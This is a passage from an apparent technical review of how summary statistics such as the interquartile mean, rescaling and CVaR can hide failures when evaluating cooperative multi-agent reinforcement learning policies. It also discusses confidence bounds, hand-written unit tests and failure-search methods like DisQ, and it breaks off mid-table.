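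The mean suits that purpose badly because one or two tasks can dominate it. Two algorithms in the study scored above 50 on one Atari game, on a scale where an average human scores 1. The median avoids this problem, but it doesn't change if an algorithm scores zero on nearly half the tasks. It is also unstable. Comparing medians reliably on one set of 26 games took about 50 to 100 runs. The interquartile mean resists extreme scores and gives steadier estimates than the median.

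Agarwal and colleagues did not propose it as a safety measure or as the only number to report. They also recommended confidence intervals and performance profiles, which plot the share of runs scoring above each level and so include the bad runs. They called the choice of the best summary an open question.

*Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022) later recommended the interquartile mean for combining tasks in cooperative multi-agent learning, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues used it to combine scores from different partners. Dropping the extreme scores is harder to justify when they come from different tasks or partners. An unusually bad training run may be bad luck, but a policy that reliably scores −200 with a certain partner will do so again. Lim, Sha and colleagues (2025) similarly object in *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement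 Learning* that the interquartile mean "eliminates entire tasks rather than statistical anomalies".

Policy A could score −200 in five of the 20 conditions and still have an interquartile mean of 100, although its plain mean would be 25. With nine such failures, its median would still be 100, but its plain mean would be −35.

Trimming has changed rankings in published results. In *SUN* (2026), a single-agent study of novelty-seeking, one variant of the method collapsed in some training runs on the two hardest mazes. That variant ranked second by interquartile mean but fifth by median. The median exposed the collapse better here, probably because the study averaged the runs in each maze before taking the median. *SUN* defends the interquartile mean as a measure of typical performance, which is reasonable for readers who want to know typical performance.

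*R2R2* (2026) treats the same property as a drawback. It adds a term to the training of simulated walking robots to keep their networks from degrading when training reuses old data heavily. In the most demanding setting, this raised the mean score from 1.02 to 1.24 and the interquartile mean from 0.97 to 1.13. The study concludes that the interquartile mean "masks" the failed runs that the new term prevents. That is probably part of why the mean rose more, but the interquartile mean also leaves out the best scores. The largest gain came on a task where the improved robots reached one of their three highest scores, so some of the difference may come from higher top scores rather than fewer failures.

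The optimality gap, another measure that Agarwal and colleagues recommend, is the average shortfall from a target score. It ignores anything above the target. With a target of 60 points, policy A has a gap of 26 and policy B has none. With a target of 100, the gaps are 30 and 40, so A looks better again. The order changes at a target of about 89, so the tester has to choose the target before seeing the scores. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) reports both the interquartile mean and the optimality gap, but warns that "aggregates can hide more than they show". In that study, the algorithm that seemed best depended on the metric, the data and the tuning budget.

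### Averaging over training runs

Researchers often train a method several times and average the results, which is a sensible way to measure how good the method is. But a user runs only one of the resulting policies.

Suppose a developer trains policy A's method five times. Each run produces a policy that scores −200 in two of the 20 conditions and 100 in the rest, but the two conditions are different every time. If the tester averages the five runs in each condition, ten conditions show

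$$\frac{4 \times 100 - 200}{5} = 40$$

points and the other ten show 100. The table then contains no negative score at all, although every one of the five policies fails badly in two places. Even a tester who looks up the worst condition will find only 40 points.

An average over runs can also be far from the score of any single run. On one task in *R2R2*, in which a simulated humanoid has to stand up, five runs of one agent averaged 144.9 points with a standard deviation of 305.2. Those figures fit one run that scored about 690 and four that scored about 8, in which case most users would have received a robot that hardly stands.

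### Rescaling by range

Rescaling lets researchers average scores from tasks that use different units. One common method sets the lowest possible score in each condition to 0 and the highest to 1. In a condition with a wide range of possible scores, a large loss can become a small fraction.

Suppose scores can range from 0 to 100 in policy A's 18 good conditions and from −1,000 to 100 in its two bad ones. Rescaling each condition's range to 0–1 turns A's score of −200 in the bad conditions into 0.73 and policy B's score of 60 into 0.96. B's 260-point advantage there shrinks to 0.24, while A's 40-point advantage in the other conditions becomes 0.40. A now averages 0.97 and B 0.64, and A's worst score of 0.73 looks respectable.

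Dividing by a small number has the opposite effect and can make one success outweigh all the other results. *R2R2* divides scores by those of a baseline agent, which averaged only 7.1 points on the standing-up task, so the average of 144.9 became a score of about 20. This raised the mean over 11 tasks from 1.00 to 2.74, although the other ten tasks averaged 0.99 and the score on one of them had fallen by nearly half. The interquartile mean rose only from 0.98 to 1.01, so in this case trimming summarized the results more accurately.

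Lim and colleagues found the same problem in 26 Atari games. Researchers often rescale scores in these games so that random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1. Agents can then earn very high scores in games where people barely beat random play. The agent with the best overall mean, 1.46, did the worst of those compared on the 13 games where agents tend to struggle. Its average on the other 13 games was 21 times its average on those.

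Lim and colleagues had sorted the games by the results of four similar earlier agents, so some gap between the groups was to be expected. The new agent's last place in the harder group is more informative, because its own scores were not used to sort the games.

### Higher rewards and more failures

Average reward and failure rate can even rise together. In Coin Collector, two agents gather coins on a grid within a time limit. Gross and colleagues ran 25,000 episodes from random starts with a pair of agents that shared one network, then tried three methods for finding starts that lead to failure. The first selected random starts where the two agents' predictions of the return disagreed strongly. The second used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the starting positions that gave the lowest returns. The third combined the first two.

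| Starting positions | Average reward | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 21.41 | 8.6% |
| Strong disagreement | 23.56 | 13.2% |
| Genetic search | 23.71 | 15.3% |
| Both methods | 27.55 | 25.0% |

The combined method found failures at almost three times the rate of random testing, but a tester who looked only at average reward would have concluded that all three methods were worse than random testing at finding them. Successful episodes must have scored enough higher under the combined method to offset the extra failures. For example, if failed episodes averaged zero in both cases, successful ones rose from about 23 points under random testing to 37 under the combined method.

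Gross and colleagues suspect that the genetic search produced this pattern, because starting positions explain only 3–4% of the variation in returns in this game, so the search was mostly following chance. But the first method shows the same pattern without a genetic search. The pattern didn't appear in a pair of agents with separate networks, so it may be specific to one trained pair. It is still a clear example of average reward being misleading. In Overcooked, hand-written tests of unusual situations have also contradicted average reward.

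### Right answers from a team that isn't cooperating

A good average can also hide how a team achieved it. In *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown*, So, Jang and Kim (2026) studied teams of language-model agents. A training procedure chose each agent's role and which agents could message each other. The researchers trained each team on one of six subjects and tested it on all six. A team trained on legal questions got 41.8% of science questions right, slightly more than the 38.9% that a team trained on science got right.

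The legal team's cooperation looked much worse than its accuracy. So and colleagues measured role alignment, which is high when an agent's output resembles its role description and differs from what the other agents write. The legal team's role alignment on science questions was 22% of its value on legal questions. A second measure rates whether the messages between agents are useful, with more weight on messages that resemble the receiving agent's output. It was positive for law and negative for science. In the logs, an agent assigned to extract legal text tried to do physics calculations, and a "validator" ignored the work it received and solved the problem again.

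So and colleagues call this illusory coordination and argue that the individual models were strong enough to answer correctly without real teamwork. In one experiment that supports this, they kept a team's roles but replaced its message links with links learned for other subjects, and accuracy fell by only 1.24 percentage points on average.

Both measures need some caution. A physics answer will differ from the description of a legal role, so role alignment would fall even if the agent did something sensible. A language model also judged which messages were useful. Across the six subjects, accuracy had almost no correlation with either measure, so poor cooperation by these measures did not reliably lead to wrong answers. The legal team's result is therefore not a catastrophic failure. Such a team could still fail on a task that no member can do alone, and its accuracy on easier tasks would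 not reveal this risk.

In the same experiments, a team trained on detective puzzles got between 35.8% and 54.4% right on five subjects but only 19.5% on true-or-false questions, where guessing would get about half right. Its average over the six subjects, 44.1%, hid this low score. Role alignment didn't reveal the failure either, because it remained at 82% of its value on detective puzzles.

### When the mean is the right measure

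For some decisions, policy A is the better choice. Suppose a company will run 1,000 shifts, each in a condition chosen at random from the 20, and cares only about total points. Policy A would earn about 70,000 points and policy B exactly 60,000. The standard deviation of A's total is about 2,800 points, so A would almost certainly finish ahead.

This holds only if the test weights match actual use. Policy A averages $100 - 300p$ points, where $p$ is the share of shifts in the two bad conditions. In the test, $p$ is 10%, and A falls behind B once $p$ exceeds 13.3%. A modest error in predicting which partners and layouts will come up could therefore reverse the decision.

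Averaging is also only appropriate if gains in one place can offset losses in another, and they can't when the gains and losses fall on different people. Someone who always works as partner 2 in layout 2 loses 200 points on every shift, even if the policy does well elsewhere.

Finally, the average is a good guide only if no single loss is intolerable. If a score of −200 means that someone is injured or the company has to close, policy A has a 35% chance of getting through ten random shifts without that happening ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$). Policy B would then be the better choice, even though its average is lower.

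## Measures that reveal the failures, and how far to trust them

Policy A's two scores of −200 are easy to see in the full table of partners and layouts. That table is the best record of a test, because readers can see whether the failures share a partner or a layout and can calculate any other measure over conditions from it. If the table is too large to print, separate results for new partners and new layouts, as in Jing and colleagues' benchmark, at least keep good results on one from hiding failures on the other. But readers can't compare two policies by eye over hundreds of conditions, and each cell is an average over episodes, so testers also need a few numbers that describe the low scores.

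### Formulas for the low scores

Let $J_1, \dots, J_N$ be the mean returns in the $N$ conditions, and $J_{(1)} \le J_{(2)} \le \dots$ the same returns in ascending order. The failure threshold $\theta$ is zero in this example, and $n_\theta$ is the number of conditions with a mean return below it. $J^*_c$ is the best response's return in condition $c$, which is 120 for every condition in this example.

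| Measure | Formula | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | $J_{(1)}$ | −200 | 60 |
| 10th percentile | $J_{(k)}$, with $k = 0.1N$ | −200 | 60 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | $\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} J_{(i)}$, with $k = 0.1N$ | −200 | 60 |
| Failure rate | $n_\theta / N$ | 10% | 0% |
| Mean severity | $\frac{1}{n_\theta}\sum_{J_c<\theta}(\theta - J_c)$ | 200 | no failures |
| Maximum regret | $\max_c\,(J^*_c - J_c)$ | 320 | 60 |

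The minimum gives the score in the worst tested condition but doesn't show how many other conditions are nearly as bad. A policy that scored −200 in all 20 conditions would have the same minimum as A. One impossible condition can also give every policy the same minimum.

A low quantile doesn't measure how bad the scores below it are. If A's worst score fell to −2,000 and its other low score stayed at −200, the 10th percentile would still be −200. A small change in the chosen quantile can also change the result sharply, since A's 15th percentile is 100. With so few conditions, the result also depends on how the software calculates percentiles. A common default interpolates between neighbouring scores and puts A's 10th percentile at 70, which hides the collapse.

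Failure rate and mean severity should be reported together. If retraining left A's two failures unchanged and added five new ones at −10, mean severity would fall from 200 to 64, which looks like progress, but the failure rate would rise from 10% to 35%. The product of rate and severity, which is the average shortfall over all conditions, would rise from 20 to 22.5 points.

Maximum regret shows how much a better policy could have gained, but it misses losses that no policy could avoid. It can also rank policies very differently from the minimum. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, trained a separate policy for each measure in a three-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, the players earn 4 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other nothing. The training partners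 followed nine fixed strategies, such as always defecting or copying the other player's last move.

| Policy trained for | Average score | Lowest score | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 |
| Highest minimum | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Lowest maximum regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 |
| Nothing (random play) | 7.40 | 1.50 | 5.50 |

Each policy scored best on the measure it had trained for. The policy with the highest minimum score mostly defects, which secures about one point per round with any partner. But the test also pairs each policy with a copy of itself, and two players who always defect earn 3 points each, when cooperating would have earned them 12 each. That gap of 9 probably explains why the policy's maximum regret is worse than random play's. The players in this game have separate payoffs, so defecting earns more points than it would in a fully cooperative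 task.

### Choosing the share for CVaR

CVaR depends on both the number of failures and their severity, but the tester has to choose how many of the worst conditions to include. For policy A, the choice matters a great deal:

| Share of conditions | Calculation | CVaR of policy A |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% (2 conditions) | −400 / 2 | −200 |
| Worst 25% (5 conditions) | (−400 + 300) / 5 | −20 |
| Worst 40% (8 conditions) | (−400 + 600) / 8 | 25 |
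| All 20 conditions | (−400 + 1,800) / 20 | 70 |

If the rule is that CVaR must be positive, policy A fails at a share of 25% and passes at 40%. For any share $\alpha$ of at least 10%, A's CVaR is $100 - 30/\alpha$, so it is positive only for shares above 30% and exceeds policy B's 60 only for shares above 75%. The tester therefore has to fix both the share and the failure threshold before the test.

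A second definition of CVaR helps in choosing the share. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes CVaR as the average score after the worst allowed change in the probabilities. With a share of 25%, no condition may become more than four times as common as in the test. A's two bad conditions could then make up 40% of use instead of 10%, and the average would be 0.4 × (−200) + 0.6 × 100 = −20. If a tester believes that no condition will be more than twice as common in use as in the test, the matching share is 50%, and A's CVaR is 40.

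Published rankings also change with the share of worst cases that CVaR averages. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) compared five agents controlling simulated robots under 432 attacks by programs that distort what a robot senses. An agent that failed catastrophically under some attacks ranked first by both mean and median, ahead of one that never did. In a walking task, the paper's own method had a higher CVaR than an older method for shares up to 2%, but a lower CVaR for larger shares. These are single-agent tests, so they support the argument about measures but are not evidence about cooperation.

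Tied scores can make CVaR useless if the tester applies the usual formula literally. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, define it as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \mathbb{E}\left[X \mid X \le \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X)\right],$$

where the value at risk, $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha$, is the $\alpha$-quantile. This works when scores vary continuously. But policy A's 25% quantile is 100, and all 20 of its scores are at or below 100, so the formula returns the ordinary mean of 70. Ties are common in Overcooked. Sorting the scores and averaging exactly the lowest quarter avoids the problem.

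### Bad conditions and bad episodes

A policy can fail every time in a few conditions or occasionally in all of them. Suppose policy C scores 100 in nine episodes out of ten and −200 in the tenth, with every partner and layout. Its mean score is 70 in every condition.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest condition mean | −200 | 60 | 70 |
| CVaR over condition means, worst 10% | −200 | 60 | 70 |
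| CVaR over all episodes, worst 10% | −200 | 60 | −200 |
| Conditions with a mean below zero | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Episodes below zero | 10% | 0% | 10% |

The condition means hide C's failures completely and make C look safer than B. The pooled episodes reveal the failures but don't distinguish C from A. The distinction matters because a user could avoid using A in two pairings of partner and layout, but has no such way to make C safe. A tester should therefore calculate CVaR twice, once over the condition means and once over the episodes within each condition.

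Chan and colleagues similarly separate two kinds of risk. They measure risk across training runs by applying CVaR to the runs' final scores, and risk in use by applying it to repeated episodes of one finished policy. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) still uses both kinds of measure. Neither scheme separately measures variation across partners and layouts, so a cooperative test has to add that.

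Some published minimums mix the levels. Andam and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes per attack and took the interquartile mean for each before looking for the worst attack. This finds attacks that usually work but can miss ones that cause a disaster once in ten episodes. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) instead ran 50 episodes with randomly drawn physical settings, such as mass and speed, and reported the worst result. That result could come from a bad setting or from one unlucky episode in an ordinary one, and only repeated episodes with the same setting would show which.

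### ROTATE's lowest scores

Wang, Rahman and colleagues report each method's lowest score with any test partner, as a fraction of that partner's reference score. The methods include Minimax Return, which generates training partners that lower the team's return, and PAIRED, which generates partners that widen the gap between the policy and a best response.

| Method | Foraging | Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantages | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Forced Coordination |
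|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROTATE | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Minimax Return | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| COLE | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| PAIRED | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Fictitious co-play | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| BRDiv | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| CoMeDi | 0.78 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.42 |

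Methods with similar mean scores can differ in these minimums. In Coordination Ring, PAIRED and COLE both averaged 101.6 points, but PAIRED reached 33% of the reference score with its worst partner, while COLE reached 22% with its own. CoMeDi averaged 111.6 points there, close to ROTATE's 115.5, but its lowest score was 0.28, compared with 0.42 for ROTATE.

ROTATE has the highest minimum score in five of the six tasks, but its confidence interval overlaps a rival's in four of those five and touches one in the fifth, Coordination Ring. Wang, Rahman and colleagues conclude that ROTATE avoids collapse with any particular partner. That is generous for Cramped Room, where its worst partnership earned about a third of what was possible. Whether this counts as a collapse depends on the failure threshold.

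They also tested every method with imitation models of human players. These scores are fractions of what the imitation model earns with a copy of itself. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores and do not appear in the study.

| Method | Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantages | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Forced Coordination | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
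| ROTATE | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| CoMeDi | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| COLE | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| BRDiv | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| PAIRED | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Minimax Return | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| Fictitious co-play | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

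Minimax Return and BRDiv have similar averages, about 0.54 and 0.58, but their lowest scores in any kitchen are 0.25 and 0.50. On this evidence, someone who needs an acceptable score in every kitchen would prefer BRDiv. But with the worst partner, Minimax Return scores higher than BRDiv in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, and BRDiv falls to 0.13 in Coordination Ring. The lowest score across kitchens with one kind of partner is therefore no substitute for the lowest score across partners.

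### Layouts ranked by their low scores

Rutherford and colleagues introduced a CVaR test over layouts in 2024. They generated 10,000 random but solvable layouts, ran the policy for 10 episodes on each and picked out the layouts with the lowest success rates. They then reran the policy on those layouts and reported only the new results. In single-robot navigation, all the training methods had similar success rates over the full set but differed clearly on their worst layouts. In a grid maze, most methods also performed similarly on a hand-designed test set but differed on the CVaR test.

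The second run is necessary because a low score can be bad luck. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) gives an example in which a policy's true success rate is 0.5 on each of 2,000 layouts. With four episodes per layout, about one layout in 16 shows no successes and a quarter show exactly one. The worst 25% of layouts are therefore all unlucky cases, and their average measured success rate is 0.19 instead of 0.5.

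The minimum has the same bias. If 20 conditions all have a true mean of 100 and each estimate has a standard error of 10, the lowest estimate will average about 81. The bias grows with the number of conditions and shrinks with more episodes in each, so minimums from tests of different sizes aren't directly comparable.

Gilewicz and colleagues correct for this by running two sets of episodes. They rank the layouts on the first set and score them on the second, then swap the sets and average the two results. They used this method to compare 14 ways of choosing training terrain for simulated four-legged robots. The method removes the effect of bad luck from the score, but it makes performance on the worst layouts look slightly better than it is, because noisy rankings miss some of the layouts that are truly worst. Running more episodes per layout reduces this error.

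Both studies used CVaR for single robots or agents and varied only the layout. A cooperative test can follow the same procedure by treating each pairing of partner and layout as one unit. The fresh episodes correct only for luck within those pairings, so they don't show how the policy would perform with partners outside the test.

### When no episode fails

Wang, Rahman and colleagues ran 64 episodes with each partner. If none of 64 episodes falls below the failure threshold, the failure rate could still be well above zero. A policy that fails at rate $p$ gets through $n$ independent episodes without failing with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence bound, as *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, sets out:

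$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Episodes without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

When some episodes fail, the Clopper–Pearson method gives the corresponding bound, which is the highest failure rate at which the observed number of failures, or fewer, would still occur with 5% probability. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying finished policies, computes the bound for $k$ failures in $n$ episodes as a quantile of the beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k$. One failure in 64 gives an upper bound of 7.2%. *CORE-RL* certifies a policy only if this bound is below the user's limit. To certify a failure rate below 5%, a tester needs 59 episodes with no failures or 93 with at most one. The tester has to fix the number of episodes in advance, because adding episodes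 until the bound passes makes a false pass more likely.

Ordinary confidence intervals can be badly wrong when failures are rare. Suppose a policy scores 100 points in 96% of episodes and loses 2,000 in the rest, so its true mean is 16. It has about a 7% chance of scoring 100 in all 64 test episodes. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed scores, would then give an interval of 100 to 100, because every observed score is 100. The bound on the failure rate would still work.

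If a tester calculates a separate 95% bound for each of 20 conditions, the chance that at least one is wrong can be much higher than 5%. Dividing the 5% equally among the conditions gives bounds that all hold at once with 95% confidence, but it raises the upper limit on the failure rate after 64 episodes without a failure from 4.6% to 8.9%. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) makes a similar adjustment when it compares several robot-team policies with one reference policy. It runs the final comparison on fresh scenarios and accepts a policy only if there is enough confidence that its success rate is no more than five percentage points below the reference.

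Comparing failure rates takes far more episodes than most tests include. According to *Physical AI*, an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60% and 70% requires about 356 independent trials per policy. It also notes that robot trials are often not independent because they share an operator or a setup, which reduces the effective number of trials.

### Partners that nobody tested

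Running more episodes with the same partners doesn't help a tester find other partners that cause a collapse. Suppose 10% of all partners cause one, and the tester draws partners independently at random. The chance of missing all such partners is $0.9^9 \approx 39\%$ with nine draws and $0.9^{13} \approx 25\%$ with 13. The tester needs 29 draws to bring it below 5%.

Wang, Rahman and colleagues chose their 9 to 13 partners per task for diversity rather than at random. Their tests may therefore have been more or less likely to include a bad partner than these figures suggest, and their results give no confidence bound for future partners. Even if nine partners were drawn at random and none caused a collapse, up to 28% of possible partners could still cause one. Testing each of the nine in five layouts would produce 45 conditions, but the sample would still contain only nine partners.

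The lowest observed score therefore tends to be too low for the tested conditions, because noise pushes some estimates down, but it can be far too high for the untested ones. If policy A's tester had left out both bad pairings, the minimum would have been 100.

In their cooking experiment, Villin and colleagues used the same procedure with different random seeds to create 10 partners for training and another 10 for testing. The policy trained to raise its lowest score averaged at least 225 points with the training partners, but only 66 with the worst new one. Poorer cooperation may not explain the whole drop, because the new partners seem to have been less capable. The policy's maximum regret was 266 with both groups.

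Villin and colleagues also prove a guarantee for untested partners that resemble tested ones. Take the state in which two partners' behaviour differs most, and add up the differences between their action probabilities there. If the total is less than $\varepsilon$, the tested policy's returns with the two partners differ by less than

$$\frac{\varepsilon\, T^2 R_{\max}}{2},$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward or penalty in one step. The guarantee is sound but too weak for long games. In standard Overcooked, with 400 steps and rewards of 20 points, $\varepsilon$ would have to be below 0.0000125 to ensure that the scores differ by less than one soup. Two people, or two separately trained agents, will never be that similar.

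A good minimum for one kind of change also does not carry over to another. In more than 82,000 experiments with simulated robot teams, traffic signals and power grids, Li and colleagues found that policies that coped with disturbed actions across the whole team could still fail when a single agent received faulty observations. Testers should report the minimum separately for each kind of change and not extend it to kinds they did not test.

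### Variation between training runs

All these bounds apply to one finished policy. A claim about a training method also has to account for the chance that another run produces a worse policy. If six independent runs all avoid collapse, up to 39% of future runs could still collapse, by the same formula as for episodes.

Chan and colleagues recommend reporting both the spread across runs and the CVaR of the final scores. They measure spread as the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, which can miss one bad run in five, so the CVaR is also needed. When they compared common algorithms on Atari games and simulated control tasks, the algorithms with the best median score were not always the most reliable.

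Large variation between runs can even help a method look good in a significance test, as Gilewicz and colleagues point out about their own results. They placed a method in the top group for a robot if its mean was not significantly below the best. For one robot, a method that averaged 70.3% success with a standard deviation of 26.4 points qualified, while one that averaged 90.2% with a standard deviation of 0.7 points didn't. Five runs were too few to show that the erratic method was worse than the best one, which averaged 91.2%. The method outside the top group is the better choice for a reader who needs a dependable robot.

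Wang, Rahman and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by resampling six training runs while keeping the test partners fixed. ROTATE's interval in Cramped Room, 0.32 to 0.36, therefore describes how much the lowest score might change if someone retrained the method and tested it with the same nine partners. Different partners could produce a score well outside that range.

### A minimum report

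A tester should publish at least the information in the following table, along with the full table of conditions. The example uses policy A and assumes that it came from one training run and that, within each condition, it scored the same in all 64 episodes. Maximum regret is a useful addition when the tester has trained best responses for the worst conditions.

| Item | What to report | Policy A |
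|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average over conditions, with weights fixed before the test | 70 |
| Worst condition | Its partner, layout and score on fresh episodes | −200, with partner 2 in layout 2 and partner 4 in layout 4 |
| CVaR over conditions | The share, fixed before the test, and the score | −20 for the worst 25% |
| CVaR within conditions | The lowest value in any condition, with its share of episodes | −200 for the worst 10% |
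| Failure rate | The threshold, and separate rates for conditions and episodes | Below 0: 2 of 20 conditions, 128 of 1,280 episodes |
| Severity | Mean shortfall below the threshold among failures | 200 points |
| Counts | Partners, layouts, episodes per condition and training runs | 4, 5, 64 and 1 |
| Interval for episodes | Upper 95% bound on the failure rate in a condition without failures | 4.6% in each of 18 conditions |
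| Interval for partners | 95% interval for the share of partners with whom the policy fails in at least one of the tested layouts | 2 of 4 partners, so 7% to 93% if they were a random sample |

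## Searching for failures that a fixed test set misses

A fixed set of partners and layouts can reveal only the failures that those conditions trigger, and adding conditions at random finds rare failures slowly. A tester can search more directly by writing tests for risky situations, using the agents' own predictions to pick suspicious starting states, or running an automated search that alters the situation until the policy fails. It makes sense to try these in that order, because hand-written tests need no access to the policy's internals, while the automated search can take days of computing.

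### Hand-written tests

Programmers check software with unit tests, which feed a program an awkward input and compare its output with the right answer. In 2021, Knott and colleagues wrote similar tests for Overcooked agents. The tests give the agent a time limit to do something obviously sensible, such as delivering a finished soup that someone has left on a counter.

In state tests, the right action is the same with any partner. For example, if the partner already holds a dish and a pot needs an onion, the agent should fetch the onion. In partner tests, the right action depends on what the partner does, so the agent has to step aside if a partner carrying soup refuses to give way. Memory tests also require the agent to recall earlier steps, because it can't tell from a single moment whether a motionless partner is thinking or has stopped playing.

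Knott and colleagues also measured average reward with 20 validation partners, of which ten were imitation models of human play and ten were planning programs with human-like habits. The two measures can differ widely, as they did when the researchers scored one model of each kind per kitchen:

| | State tests passed | Partner tests passed | Memory tests passed | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
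| Best imitation model | 21% | 45% | 29% | 71.8 |
| Planning program fitted to human play | 81% | 74% | 53% | 77.7 |

The planning program earned only 8% more reward but passed almost four times as many state tests.

Average reward also failed to reflect the benefit of a change in training. Instead of always starting from the normal positions, some agents began training episodes from situations in recordings of two people playing. This raised test scores in almost every comparison, but average reward stayed level for agents that trained with imitation models and fell for those that trained with planning programs. Even with the change, no trained agent scored above 65% on the tests.

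Designing these tests mainly takes the time of people who know the task well, and the tests cover only what those people think of. The tests can also be easier than they look. The hand-written planning agent passed most of the memory tests without any memory of earlier play, so passing doesn't prove that an agent remembers anything useful.

Knott and colleagues also dropped situations where the right action was unclear. This is a more serious gap for cooperation, because partners need a shared convention in those situations. If the partner's hands are empty, for example, fetching a dish and fetching an onion are both reasonable. The researchers suggest that future tests could accept any of several reasonable actions. That would be fairer to the agent, but it would still miss cases where two cooks each act reasonably and get in each other's way.

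### Later test suites

*LLM-Coordination* (Agashe, Fan and colleagues, 2023) adapted the unit tests for language models. It has 66 scenarios from Overcooked, Hanabi and two chase games, each with three multiple-choice questions about the state of the game, the partner's intentions and the best next action. Most models did worst on the next action, and some did worse than random guessing. Those scores are now out of date. In cross-play on OvercookedV2, GPT-6 Astra has since outperformed every earlier method that Chirra and colleagues evaluated.

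Liu, Zhang and Huang (2024), in *Towards Real-time Adaptation of Embodied Agent in Human-Robot Collaboration*, had a language model propose kitchens, a script remove those where no soup could be made, and people review the rest. The script also calculated the share of free squares on which one cook can stand still without preventing the other from finishing the task. Across the 22 kitchens they kept, this share ranges from 88% to 7%, so the set runs from open rooms to narrow passages.

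For the more cramped kitchens, Liu and colleagues generated situations in which the two cooks' plans might conflict. Scripts checked whether both cooks wanted the same job and whether their shortest paths collided, and the researchers selected 41 scenarios. GPT-4o, an older model, correctly judged whether there was a conflict in 80% of cases but resolved only 43% of the path conflicts. With separate scores, a developer can see whether the agent needs to get better at noticing conflicts or at resolving them.

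A test is also more useful if it works for more than one policy. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) runs candidate tests with several policies that behave differently, and favours solvable tests that many of them fail. This removes impossible tests without anyone having to inspect them. However, a solvable test will look impossible if every policy in the group has the same weakness.

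### Starting states where the agents disagree

DisQ, a method that Gross and colleagues introduced in November 2026, picks out suspicious starting states before running them. It works with agents trained by deep Q-learning, in which each agent's network estimates how much reward will follow from each available action. The highest estimate is, in effect, the agent's forecast for the episode. Agents that share a reward should have similar forecasts, so a large difference suggests that at least one forecast is wrong.

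If $V_i(s)$ is agent $i$'s forecast in starting state $s$, the total disagreement is

$$D(s) = \sum_{i<j} |V_i(s) - V_j(s)|$$

If two agents forecast 100 and 20 points, $D$ is 80. The tester first measures $D$ at the start of 25 ordinary episodes and sets a threshold at the 90th percentile. DisQ then runs an episode only if $D$ at its starting state exceeds the threshold, which happens for about one state in ten. Checking a state takes one calculation per agent and no simulation, so rejected states add almost no computation.

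DisQ succeeded most clearly in Speaker Listener, a game where one agent knows the goal but can't move and has to direct the other. Gross and colleagues tried it with random starting states and with genetic search, limiting each method to 25,000 starting states.

| Method | Failures, agents share a network | Failure rate | Failures, separate networks | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random states | 1,250 of 25,000 | 0.050 | 1,250 of 25,000 | 0.050 |
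| Random states with DisQ | 385 of 3,535 | 0.109 | 491 of 4,310 | 0.114 |
| Genetic search | 2,012 of 25,000 | 0.080 | 2,691 of 25,000 | 0.108 |
| Genetic search with DisQ | 619 of 3,395 | 0.182 | 1,008 of 4,444 | 0.227 |

With separate networks, the combined method found 1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes, while random testing needed 25,000 episodes to find 1,250. The combined method also produced the failure rate of 0.182 for the shared network. DisQ alone roughly doubled the failure rate. The baseline rate of 0.050 follows from the 5th-percentile threshold, so it doesn't measure how safe the team is. The search therefore found unusually poor episodes, which may or may not have been catastrophic.

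### Failures without disagreement

In two of the games, Gross and colleagues ran 5,000 random episodes per setting without any filter and checked when, if ever, the agents in the failed episodes disagreed:

| Game and training | Disagreement at the start | Only later | Never |
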